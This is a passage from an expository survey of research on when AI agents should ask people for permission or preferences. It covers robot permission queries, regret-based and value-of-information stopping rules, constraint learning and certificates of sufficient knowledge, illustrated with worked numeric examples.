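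$$p\times\frac{\text{blocking sets it would hit}}{\text{blocking sets left}}+(1-p)\times\frac{\text{routes it would close}}{\text{routes left}}.$$

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75 and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with the door.

The rule can give a poor order when one ending is much more likely than the other. Suppose the owner would allow the door with probability 0.9 but each box with probability 0.1. The door scores slightly higher, 0.55 against 0.5, and starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the boxes first takes 2.09, because the owner will probably refuse both. A second rule gives this better order. The agent estimates how many more questions each ending would need, weights each estimate by the chance of that ending, and asks the question that should leave the lowest total.

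Zhang and colleagues did not settle how much worse than the best order the simpler rule can be, but an earlier theorem sets a limit. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) studies how to determine whether a logical statement is true when each fact needs its own test, as in medical diagnosis. "Some route has all its permissions" is such a statement. The paper's method multiplies the number of open routes by the number of blocking sets not yet hit, and chooses the test expected to reduce that product most. If all questions are equally burdensome, it makes the same choices as the simpler rule. With *d* routes and *k* blocking sets, the average number of questions is at most ln(*kd*) + 1 times the lowest possible. For two routes and two blocking sets, that is about 2.4 times. In the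 example where the rule went wrong, it asked 1.3 times as many questions as necessary.

Even the best order can take many more questions than the final proof uses. For example, a robot might have 100 possible routes, each crossing a different carpet, with chances of permission of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/101. One yes proves that there is a permitted route, and only 100 noes prove that there isn't, so someone who knew all the answers would need to cite fewer than two of them on average. The robot has to ask about 5.2 questions on average, even if it asks about the most likely carpets first. *Evaluation of DNF Formulas* (2013) proves that this gap can be exponential. So an agent that asks nine questions and relies on two of the answers hasn't necessarily wasted the other seven.

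### Carpets in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested their rules on a 6 by 6 grid with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials per setting. Both rules asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy, and fewer than simpler methods such as pursuing the most likely plan. With 14 carpets, the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question, far longer than either rule. The rule that weighs the two endings came closer to the optimum but needed slightly more computation.

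They then varied how permissive the owner was. A rule that only looks for a safe plan did well when permission was likely, and one that only tries to prove that no safe plan exists did well when permission was unlikely. The two combined rules stayed close to the optimum throughout.

On a larger grid, with 10 by 10 squares, 40 carpets and 20 walls, listing every route would have taken the robot too long. It spent five seconds listing what it could, chose a question from the incomplete lists and used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The rule that weighs both endings again did best. It came closest to an imaginary robot that knew all the answers in advance and asked only the questions needed for its proof.

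The linear program makes these shortcuts acceptable. An incomplete list or a bad guess about what the owner will allow may make the robot ask a needless question, but it can't make a forbidden plan permitted.

### Improving a plan that is already safe

Once the robot has a safe plan, it could start work, but asking another question might give it a faster plan. The 2018 paper covers this case, where the robot may interrupt the owner once to ask about a fixed number of features.

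Suppose a robot can reach the switch in 20 seconds while avoiding all the carpets. Crossing carpet 1 cuts the time to 12 seconds, crossing carpets 1 and 2 to 10, and crossing only carpet 3 to 11. The robot may ask about two carpets. Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse the robot does than if it had asked the best possible question.

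| Carpets in the question | Worst case | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The owner allows only carpet 3 | 20 − 11 = 9 seconds |
| 1 and 3 | The owner allows only carpets 1 and 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 seconds |
| 2 and 3 | The owner allows only carpets 1 and 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 seconds |

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3. A greedy method that starts from the fastest route would ask about 1 and 2 and could lose 9 seconds. In 1,500 simulated trials with 10 carpets, the 2018 algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared, and was much faster. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

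Permissions can also come with conditions. An owner might let the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. In a test with such conditions, the greedy method used both its questions to ask whether the robot could open the door and whether it could leave it open. The 2018 algorithm asked about opening the door and about the carpet, because leaving the door open would save only the one step needed to close it, and the carpet could save more.

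### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs require a correct model of what each action does, as well as a complete list of features. If the robot doesn't know that pushing a box also scratches the floor, permission to move the box doesn't make the plan safe. The owner also has to understand the questions. For example, an owner might give the robot permission to open a door without thinking about the cat on the other side.

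Both papers also assume that each permission is independent of the others, but an owner who keeps glassware in one box probably keeps it in the other. If the two boxes always get the same answer, the robot needs to ask about only one of them, and the average in the earlier example falls from 1.7 questions to 1.5. A robot that ignores the connection still reaches the right conclusion, but it asks more questions than it needs to.

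When a robot asks its owner for permission, a mistaken no makes it take a longer route or give up, while a mistaken yes leads it to do something the owner minds. The risk of acting on a mistaken yes grows with the number of permissions a plan uses. If 3% of the permissions an owner gives are mistakes, a plan that relies on ten of them has about a 26% chance of including at least one mistake.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot with the opposite default, which assumes that none of its actions does harm until feedback suggests otherwise. It groups similar situations, asks most often in the groups where its predictions have been wrong, and applies what it learns to situations it hasn't asked about. Zhang and colleagues' robot may do nothing if it runs out of questions too early, whereas this one may break a vase because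 it counts an action as harmless unless it has learned to predict the harm.

Their robot also chooses how to ask. It can request approval of an action, a correction, a demonstration or a choice between two actions. It considers how much it would learn from each, how much effort each would take the person, and how likely the person is to reply. A badly chosen format can mislead the robot. When a person has to choose between two equally safe actions, for instance, the robot records the rejected one as unacceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian likewise assume that any feedback the robot receives is accurate.

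### When the goal is known but a limit isn't

Some permissions are yes or no, such as whether the agent may dirty a carpet, but many are a matter of degree. Passengers accept some hard braking from a self-driving car but would struggle to put a number on how much. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the agent can calculate how well each option meets the goal but must ask people whether the option is acceptable.

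Their example is a manufacturer who wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to ask customers whether they like the cookie. Suppose there are five recipes, with 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 calories, and customer trials are perfectly reliable. If the first two recipes fail the 95% requirement and the third meets it, the 120-calorie cookie is the best permitted option. The manufacturer doesn't need to test the other two, because they have more calories whether or not customers like them.

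Real trials are noisy. In the formal version, each option is a list of features *x* with a known reward $\theta^\top x$. The option is allowed if $\phi^\top x\le 0$, but the agent doesn't know φ, and each test of an option gives the value of $\phi^\top x$ plus a random error. Lindner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the tests needed to tell a problem apart from the most similar one with a different answer. To do so with a chance of error of at most δ, the average number of tests must be at least

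$$2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\times\max_{x:\;\theta^\top x\,\ge\,\theta^\top x^*}\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2},$$

where $x^*$ is the best permitted option and λ is the share of tests that goes to each option. The top of the fraction measures how uncertain the agent remains about an option when it divides its tests in this way. The bottom is the square of the option's distance from the limit. If there is only one option, 0.1 from the limit, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs at least 424 tests on average to be 95% sure which side it is on. At half that distance, it needs about 1,700.

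The maximum covers only options at least as good as $x^*$. As with the cookies, the agent has to confirm that $x^*$ is allowed and that every better option is forbidden.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning, keeps a list of options that might still be the answer. It removes an option once it has enough evidence that the option is forbidden, allowed, or worse than the best allowed option found so far. It tests only to reduce uncertainty about the options still on the list, and stops when the list is empty. In the hardest cases, the number of tests it needs matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. When the researchers added features that had no bearing on the choice, methods that spread their tests evenly needed more tests, but this algorithm didn't.

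They also used it to choose a controller for a simulated car that should hold a target speed without drifting out of its lane or getting too close to other cars. The algorithm needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers to keep its guarantee. It needed about 1,000, and still chose correctly, when they used narrower margins of error than the theory supports. A company with thousands of test drivers might be able to collect that many answers, but an agent with one passenger can't.

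The limits transferred well to new tasks. A car that treated preferences as strict limits needed no retuning to pull over when the researchers told it to, or to stop when three vehicles blocked the road. Another car treated the same preferences as a penalty, tuned for the original task of holding its speed. The penalty was so strong that this car stayed in its lane when told to pull over, and when the three vehicles blocked the road, it tried to drive between them. A limit learned for one task can therefore save an agent from asking again in the next.

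### When the goal is uncertain too

Sometimes the agent doesn't know how good its options are either. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider tasks with several limits, where the agent can test an option's quality and each limit separately. The agent can reject an option by showing that it breaks one limit or is worse than a permitted alternative, but to accept one it has to check every limit and show that no other permitted option is better.

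Neither checking all the permissions first nor comparing the options first reliably keeps the number of tests low. When four of five options were attractive but forbidden, checking permissions first took 0.58 times as many tests as Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm, while comparing quality first took 3.09 times as many. When all five were allowed, checking permissions first took 3.13 times as many and comparing quality first took 0.84 times as many. In a mixed case, both orders took at least 3.4 times as many. Their algorithm considers permission and quality together and rejects each option on whichever ground is easier to establish. It can also conclude that no option is permitted.

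One test used data from a drug trial, with limits of 50% on the chance of any adverse event and 25% on the chance of infection. The most effective dose, 300 mg, exceeds both limits. Only 150 mg meets both. Even the placebo exceeds the first limit, because 58% of the placebo group had adverse events.

An agent may also have to work with a fixed number of questions. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) gives a method whose chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially as that number grows. The rate is the fastest possible in the long run, but that guarantee is of little use to an agent allowed only three questions.

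Insisting on the best permitted option can also make the task needlessly hard. In *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, Das and Basu (2026) give an example in which moving one limit by 0.005 changes which choice is best, and the number of tests needed rises into the tens of thousands. They therefore require only a choice that is close to the best and, with high probability, within the limits. The agent can accept a slightly worse option and ask far fewer questions, without loosening the limits.

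## When can it stop asking about trade-offs?

Questions about permission eventually end, because the robot can stop once it has found an open route or knows that every route is closed. Questions about trade-offs could go on forever, because trade-offs are a matter of degree. An agent that knows a traveller values an hour at between $30 and $40 can still ask whether an hour is worth more than $35, and then whether it is worth more than $37.50. The agent needs a *stopping rule*, a condition for when to stop asking and act.

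In *UCP-Networks* (2013), the agent stops asking about someone's preferences when some option's largest possible regret is below a threshold, or when no question would improve the choice enough to justify the burden of answering it.

### When the largest possible loss is small enough

In Boutilier and colleagues' method, the agent drops the utility functions that don't fit each new answer, then repeats the earlier regret test for sufficient knowledge. It stops asking once minimax regret, the smallest of the options' largest possible regrets, is within its tolerance ε.

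Take the three fares again, with *v*, the value of the traveller's hour, somewhere between $10 and $100.

| Fare | Regret if v = 10 | Regret if v = 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $240 | $240 |
| B | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| C | $160 | $40 | $160 |

With a tolerance of $30, the agent can book B, as before. If it can tolerate only $20, it should ask whether an hour is worth at least $20. If the answer is yes, B is the best fare at every remaining value of *v*, and if the answer is no, A is. Either answer reduces minimax regret to zero, so one question is enough.

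The agent has to pick the right figure to ask about. If it halves the range each time, starting with $55, it needs seven questions to prove that B is best for a traveller who values an hour at $21. With a tolerance of $5, it can stop after three questions, when it knows that *v* is between $10 and $21.25. It then books A, which is only $3 worse than B.

This rule requires a set that contains the person's true utility function and a common unit for losses, but not probabilities. It limits the loss for this person on this occasion. Boutilier and colleagues note that some clients of automated procurement systems want such a limit. They don't want to miss savings, even if the odds of doing so are low, so an assurance about the average doesn't satisfy them.

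A known defect of the rule is that an option the agent would never choose can change its recommendation. If B sells out, C's largest regret is $160 and A's is $200, so the agent favours C. Suppose an $80 overnight bus that takes 16 hours then becomes available. If an hour is worth $100, the bus is $780 worse than C, so the agent would never book it. But if an hour is worth $10, the bus has the lowest total, which raises C's largest regret to $210. A's is still $200, so the agent switches from C to A.

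Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and concede that many people find minimax regret too cautious. They answer that a few well-chosen questions usually make regret very low. Once the agent's largest regret is $5, an odd choice between two fares can cost the traveller at most $5.

### When the next answer isn't worth the trouble

The other condition compares the benefit of an answer with the burden of giving it. Let *P*(*r*) be the probability that the person gives answer *r* to question *q*. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines the question's *expected value of information* as the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus that of the best choice now:

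$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_r P(r)\,\max_{x}\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid r]\;-\;\max_x\mathbb{E}[u(x)].$$

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI agents that talk to people. The agent scores each possible question by its value minus a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score, and acts when no question scores above zero.

If every value of *v* from $10 to $100 is equally likely, the agent would book B if it didn't ask. But *v* has a one in nine chance of being below $20, in which case A would be better by $15 on average. Asking whether an hour is worth at least $20 is therefore worth 15/9, or about $1.67. At the average value of $55 an hour, the traveller loses $0.92 if answering takes one minute and $1.83 if it takes two, so the agent should ask in the first case but not the second. An agent that follows the regret rule with a tolerance of $20 would ask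 in both cases.

The result depends on the probabilities. If the agent books mostly for students and thinks there is an even chance that *v* is below $20, the same question is worth $7.50.

Chajewska and colleagues based their probabilities on the utility functions of 51 women who were considering prenatal tests. They chose each question by its value of information and stopped when the *expected* regret of the current recommendation fell below a threshold. They suggested accounting for the difficulty of each question as an extension. With the looser of two thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst loss was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, the system asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the worst loss was 0.087. A recommendation with a small expected regret can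 therefore still lead to a large loss for a woman whose preferences are unusual.

The three quantities are related:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)\;\le\;\min_x\mathbb{E}[R(x,u)]\;\le\;\min_x\max_{u\in U}R(x,u).$$

The middle term is the lowest expected regret, which equals the value of learning the person's whole utility function. A single answer can't be worth more than that. The lowest expected regret also can't exceed minimax regret, because an option's average regret can't exceed its maximum. So if minimax regret is below the burden of a single question, no question is worth asking, whatever the probabilities. For the fares, the three numbers are $1.67, $1.67 and $30. The first two are equal because asking about $20 reveals everything that matters to the choice.

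### Looking only one question ahead

A question can be worthless by itself but valuable together with another. Imagine a $130 upgrade that includes extra legroom and access to a lounge. The traveller is equally likely to value each at $80 or at nothing, independently of the other. The upgrade is worth $80 on average, so the agent doesn't buy it. If the traveller wants legroom, the average rises to $120, which is still too low. Asking about legroom alone can't change the decision, so it has no value, and the same is true of asking about the lounge. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore stops without asking either.

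But there is a 25% chance that the traveller wants both, in which case the upgrade is worth $30 more than its price, so learning both answers is worth $7.50. If each question is a $2 nuisance, and the agent asks the second only after a yes to the first, the average nuisance is $3. Asking therefore leaves the traveller $4.50 better off on average.

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that finding the best sequence of questions would avoid this mistake but is very difficult to compute, so the usual method looks only one question ahead. An agent can partly protect itself by also checking the middle term of the inequality. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes this check for reviewers deciding whether to read more documents, who can rationally stop when even perfect information would not be worth its cost. In the upgrade example, perfect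 information is worth $7.50 and a question costs $2, so the check doesn't justify stopping. However, the check can make an agent continue for too long, because every available question may provide much less than perfect information.

Some systems measure how much information an answer would give, instead of how much it would improve the choice. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) has a robot stop asking when the burden of its best question on the person outweighs the information it would gain about their preferences. This suits a robot that will use the preferences for many tasks, but it can waste questions when there is only one task. Asking whether an hour is worth at least $55 gives the agent one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can, but the agent books B either way. Asking about $20 gives only half a bit, but the answer can change the booking.

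The agent must also be able to use the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) considers agents that generate a few candidate actions and pick the best of them. Let δ be the chance that a single candidate falls more than ε short of the best action, *D* the largest possible shortfall and *K* the number of candidates. The agent's expected shortfall is then at most

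$$\varepsilon+(D-\varepsilon)\,\delta^K.$$

Asking is sure to help, on average, if it raises the value of the best available action by more than this limit. With ε = $5, *D* = $240 and δ = 20%, the limit is $52 for an agent that considers one candidate and about $7 for an agent that considers three. If asking raises that value by $30, the guarantee covers the agent with three candidates but not the agent with one, which might learn exactly what the traveller wants and still book the wrong flight.

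### Finding a good plan and proving it

Regan and Boutilier tested the regret rule on tasks that unfold over time, where the agent doesn't know the rewards. Each question asks whether the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is at least some amount. To choose a question, the agent finds the plan with the lowest maximum regret, and the rival plan that an adversary would use to show it up. It then scores each reward by

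$$\Delta(s,a)\times\max\{f(s,a),\,g(s,a)\},$$

where Δ is the width of the range of possible values, and *f* and *g* are how often the two plans take that action in that state. The agent asks about the reward with the highest score, using the midpoint of its range. If neither plan ever uses a reward, learning it can't reduce regret, so its score is zero.

In a test on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, this method brought regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward. It asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A method that always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values reduced the uncertainty to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly because many of the answers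 did not affect the plan.

The agent found a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the plan was nearly optimal. It should ask those extra questions if a company wants a guarantee. If the agent has good probability estimates and only wants the best average result, it may be right to stop much earlier, since the remaining questions will mostly confirm the plan it already has.

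Regan and Boutilier also simulated a computing system that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and on average the agent had asked questions on only 106.5 of the combinations, or 12%. A method that planned for the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret asked questions on 68% of them. In all these tests the answers were exact, which is more realistic for a server that can run a simulation than for a person.

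### How few questions could be enough?

*Q* yes-or-no questions have at most $2^Q$ possible sequences of answers, so they can lead the agent to at most $2^Q$ different choices. If any of *k* options might be the only acceptable one, any method needs at least $\log_2 k$ questions in the worst case. For example, the agent needs at least one question for two fares and two for three or four.

Learning someone's preferences for use in many future choices takes more. Zilberstein and colleagues, who asked people how to weigh the goals of heart transplant allocation, prove a lower bound for linear utility functions, in which each of *d* goals has a fixed weight. Let η be the largest acceptable error in the utilities. There are at least $c(1/\eta)^{d-1}$ sets of weights so different from one another that no single estimate is accurate enough for two of them, where *c* doesn't depend on η. When someone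 compares two outcomes, they can prefer either one or say that it is too close to call, so *Q* answers can distinguish at most $3^Q$ cases. Therefore

$$3^Q\ge c\,(1/\eta)^{d-1}.$$

With six goals, an error of 0.05 and *c* = 1, this gives 14 questions.

The minimum is much higher if the agent assumes only that people prefer more of each goal to less. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the information needed to find the best outcome for two such people can grow exponentially with the number of goals. In their proof, each outcome does equally well on half the goals and scores nothing on the other half, and each person likes some of these outcomes and is indifferent among the rest. With 20 goals there are 184,756 such outcomes. Even with one person who likes only one of them, most comparisons would rule out just the two outcomes compared, so finding the right one could take about 92,000 questions.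 The agent can keep its interview short only by assuming that preferences have a simple structure.

### Guarantees before and after the questions

Zilberstein and colleagues combine two ways of learning the weights. In a *cutting-plane* method, the agent keeps all the weights that fit the answers so far and asks a question that cuts through the middle of them. Nobody can predict how many questions this will take, but when it stops, the size of the region of remaining weights shows how accurate the estimate is. Minimax regret gives the same kind of guarantee, also only after the answers are in.

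The other method, *iterative sieving*, starts with a large collection of possible weights, has the person sort a small random sample, and works out from the order which others it can eliminate. It does have a guarantee in advance. The expected number of questions is at most a constant times

$$d^2\ln^2(1/\eta)\,\ln\bigl(d\ln(1/\eta)\bigr).$$

For six goals and an error of 0.05, this is about 930 times the constant, so the formula shows that the interview will end but is no use for telling a participant how long it will take. In simulations, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions when high accuracy was required, and the cutting-plane method needed up to about 50. The combined method, which starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions, needed fewer than either.

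With real people, it asked 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74 across the 26 participants. People who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study, so the 39.8 average describes only people who were willing to finish.

Afterwards, each participant answered ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Allowing a margin of 0.1 in utility raised the 80.0% to 93.6%, so most of the wrong predictions were about outcomes with nearly equal utility under the weights. Language models that also read the participants' explanations did no better than the weights. The formal accuracy of 0.05 holds only for someone who answers according to exact linear weights, which these participants did only roughly.

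The researchers averaged the weights and used them to design an allocation policy. In simulation, it achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 92%. Life years had the largest average weight, and knowing that one fact about people's preferences was enough for most of the improvement in this test. The other answers helped improve the policy's fairness to disadvantaged patients, among other things.

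### How often does an agent stop too soon?

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies a stopping rule that allows for errors in the user's answers. The user compares two options at a time and gives a ratio, such as "twice as good". Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 judgments. The method ranks the options after each answer, then asks the user to compare the top option with the highest-ranked one it hasn't been compared with. Once the top option has been compared with all the others, the method moves on to the next option in the ranking.

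The agent stops when it is unlikely that the leader ℓ is more than a given percentage worse than the best option. For a tolerance of 5%, it calculates

$$\beta=\sum_{j\ne\ell}F_\nu\!\left(-\frac{\hat x_\ell-\hat x_j-\ln 0.95}{s\sqrt{R_{\ell j}}}\right)$$

and stops when β is at most 10%. Each $\hat x$ is the logarithm of an option's estimated score, and *s* is the estimated size of the user's errors. $R_{\ell j}$ shrinks as more comparisons connect the two options, directly or through others. $F_\nu$ is the Student *t* distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that allows for uncertainty about *s*. Each term gives the probability that one rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance, and adding them gives an upper limit on the probability that any rival does.

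The agent needs an initial assumption about the size of the errors. If a user has made only one comparison, judging water twice as good as coffee, an assumed error size of 0.6 gives a 17% chance that water is more than 5% worse than coffee, which is too high for the agent to stop asking. An assumed error size of 0.3 lowers that chance to 7%, which is low enough to stop.

In an example with seven drinks, the agent used the lower figure and no tolerance for loss. It began with six comparisons, which put water first. At that point, the chance of a wrong choice was at most 35%. This limit fell to 14% after one more answer and 5% after another, so the agent stopped after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons. Water also won when all 21 were used.

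The main tests were simulations with 11 or 15 options and three levels of error. The agent started with as many comparisons as there were options and could ask for up to twice that number more. With the recommended assumption of 0.6, the rule saved 11–36% of these additional comparisons, and the average loss from the final choice was 0.4–3.6%. The rule was satisfied in 28–70% of the runs, and the rest ended when the agent reached its question limit.

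When the agent stopped because of the rule, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 13.5%), against a nominal limit of 10%. With the more optimistic assumption of 0.3, the rate rose to 17.1–17.7% at the highest level of error. An agent that expects careful answers will therefore stop too soon with a careless user. An agent that reaches its limit on questions should say so, because it hasn't met the rule's standard.

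Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also looked for a guarantee that doesn't rely on probabilities. An option that wins all its direct comparisons can still finish behind a rival overall if the answers about the other options are inconsistent. With 11 options, even a leader judged nine times as good as each rival is guaranteed to win only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. In the simulations, an option that won all its comparisons was the overall winner 83–96% of the time, but with 11 or more options, the guarantee covered at most 0.2% of such cases.

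The rule also had only a modest advantage over asking a fixed number of questions. With the recommended assumption, it found the best option significantly more often in one of six scenarios than a fixed-length interview that was at least as long on average. There was no significant difference in the other five.

### Wrong answers and tired people

*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) argues that methods based on minimax regret can't handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. If a traveller says that an hour is worth at least $50 and later refuses to pay $30 to save one, no value of *v* fits both answers, so the set of plausible utility functions is empty. The agent can detect this contradiction, but a single mistaken answer is harder to notice. If an hour is worth $15 and the traveller carelessly says yes to the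 question about $20, the agent calculates a regret of zero for B, but the true regret is $15.

As with Harriet's hotel room, errors can make asking worse than not asking. Suppose the traveller answers the question about $20 wrongly 10% of the time, whatever *v* is, and all values of *v* from $10 to $100 are equally likely. An agent that trusts the answer has an expected regret of $10.83, compared with $1.67 if it books B without asking. Most of that $10.83 comes from travellers with valuable time who say no by mistake and end up on the nine-hour flight. An agent that allows for the error rate would book B whatever the traveller said, so it has no reason to ask. Asking helps only if the error rate is below about 1.5%.

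Mistakes do less damage when people make them only in close choices. If the traveller errs only when *v* is between $15 and $25, the loss is never more than $15. Chajewska and colleagues found that their system's questions were mostly far from the point where the woman would have changed her answer, which made them easier to answer. That was an unplanned benefit of asking where the best decision changes instead of trying to find each woman's exact values.

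An agent that uses regret can also allow a margin of error. If it treats each answer about *v* as accurate only to within $5, a yes to the question about $20 means *v* is at least $15, and a no means it is at most $25. Minimax regret then falls from $30 to $15 instead of to zero. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" similarly, as a sign that the true value is close to the one in the question.

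These margins add up when an agent combines answers. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if each answer may be off by δ, a conclusion that gives the answers a total weight of *B* may be off by *B*δ. With δ = 0.01 and *B* = 20, the error could be 0.2. They recommend limiting *B*, but the agent can then eliminate fewer possibilities, and the guarantee on the number of questions may no longer hold. In their simulations, a rival method that asked close to the fewest possible questions was the least accurate when the answers were noisy. The combined method had 30% less error, so asking slightly more questions than the minimum can be safer.

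As people tire, they find questions more burdensome and answer them less reliably. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* allows the penalty for asking a question to depend on how many similar questions the person has already answered, so the agent stops sooner when its questions become repetitive. Chajewska and colleagues point out, however, that a second question about the same outcome may be easier to answer immediately after the first than later. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use simulated users, who never tire, and name a test with real people as the main next step.

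### When the question shapes the answer

All these rules assume that asking a question doesn't change a person's preferences. According to Chajewska and colleagues, research on health decisions shows that the values people report depend on the order of the questions. A patient may give one value when the interviewer lowers a probability in small steps and another when the interviewer alternates between high and low probabilities. Campigotto and colleagues add that people often can't say what they want until they see possible solutions. Someone planning a house may discover how much they care about a garden only when they see a plan without one.

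*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves that information can't make the best choice worse on average. It states that the proof assumes a question changes only what the agent knows, not the available actions or their value to the person. If a question about legroom makes a traveller resent a seat they would have been happy with, the formula leaves out that harm.

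An agent can test for this by asking in two ways. If the traveller seems to value an hour at $40 when the agent starts with low prices and $70 when it starts with high ones, B is the best fare in both cases, and the agent doesn't need to decide which figure is right. If the two figures are $15 and $30, the best fare depends on how the agent asked, and more questions of the same kind may only produce a third figure. The agent can then treat everything from $15 to $30 as plausible and book B, with a regret of at most $15, or it can let the traveller choose between A and B.

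## Can sufficient knowledge be certified before the agent acts?

When an agent stops asking questions and reports that it knows enough, the person it works for may want to check. A *certificate* is an argument that the agent knows enough, which someone else can verify before the agent acts. Suppose a traveller says an hour of their time is worth between $50 and $80. The agent can show that fare B is the best of three fares whenever an hour is worth between $20 and $140. Anyone can confirm this with a few subtractions, without trusting the agent's judgement.

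That certificate covers one traveller and depends on the answer they gave. An agent that asks for the exact value of an hour can offer a stronger certificate, because it can prove in advance that the answer will settle the choice for every plausible utility function. A travel company with thousands of clients might accept a weaker one. If a short questionnaire led to the right fare for nearly everyone in a large sample, the company can estimate how often the questionnaire will fail for similar clients, but can't promise that it will work for the next client.

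### Why a proof can be hard to find

Bennouna and colleagues proved that a fixed list of questions works for everybody if it covers every difference between options that could each turn out best. In *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, Ye, Amin and Özdağlar examine how hard it is for a computer to apply this condition. Let $d^*$ be the number of independent differences that matter. When the fares differed in emissions as well as price and hours, $d^*$ was two, because the agent had to learn what an hour and a kilogram of emissions were worth.

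Computing $d^*$ is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof uses a road network in which delays could lengthen some roads, up to a fixed limit. An agent that could compute $d^*$ with and without a particular road could tell whether some pattern of delays puts that road on a shortest route. For some networks, answering that question is as hard as solving a large logical puzzle.

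Checking whether the agent already knows enough is *coNP-hard*, even when the only question is whether it can act without asking anything. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, two plausible utility functions with different best options are enough to prove that the agent doesn't know enough. Proving that it does know enough requires ruling out every such pair. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, there are tasks where the agent knows enough but no proof of this is short enough to check in a reasonable time.

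Certification is difficult because preferences can combine in so many ways. If each of 30 preferences lies in a known range, the plausible utility functions fill a box with over a billion corners, one for each combination of lowest and highest values. In the tasks that the proof constructs, a plan is certain to be best only if it is best at every corner.

This doesn't stop an agent from certifying a choice among options it can list. For each rival option, the agent sets every preference to the end of its range that most favours the rival, then checks whether the rival beats the agent's choice. With 1,000 fares and 20 preferences, this takes about 20,000 multiplications, which a phone can do almost instantly. The calculation can become hard when there are too many options to list, such as all the ways of fitting dozens of flights, hotels and meetings together. Even then, only the worst cases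 need be hard, and a particular large task may be easy. The agent can also avoid the calculation by asking about every quantity in its model, if the person has the patience.

### Certifying one person's case

Ye and colleagues also give a method that certifies a choice for one person. It works on linear problems with too many plans to list:

1. Take any utility function that fits the answers so far and find the best plan for it.
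2. For each neighbouring plan, find the plausible utility function that favours the neighbour most.
3. If no neighbour can win, stop. The plan is best for everyone who could have given these answers.
4. Otherwise, move gradually from the utility function in step 1 towards one under which a neighbour wins. Ask the person about the first neighbour to tie with the plan, then start again.

The agent needs to compare a plan only with its neighbours because, in a linear problem, a plan that beats all its neighbours beats every other plan. Asking about the first tie ensures that either plan in the question could be best. A neighbour that overtakes the plan only after another neighbour has done so may never be the best plan.

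The method needs at most $d^*$ questions, although the agent never computes $d^*$. It runs in a reasonable time if the answers are exact, the set of plausible utility functions has a simple shape, and the plans are *nondegenerate*. This last condition roughly means that only one combination of limits produces each candidate plan, so each plan has a manageable number of neighbours. Without nondegeneracy, checking even one person's case is coNP-hard.

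### From past clients to the next one

Suppose the travel company goes through *n* clients one at a time. For each client, it checks whether the questions collected so far are enough, and adds more if they aren't. Let *h* be the number of clients who made it add a question. Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the final questionnaire is insufficient for a new client is at most

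$$\frac{4}{n}\left(6h+\ln\frac{e}{\delta}\right).$$

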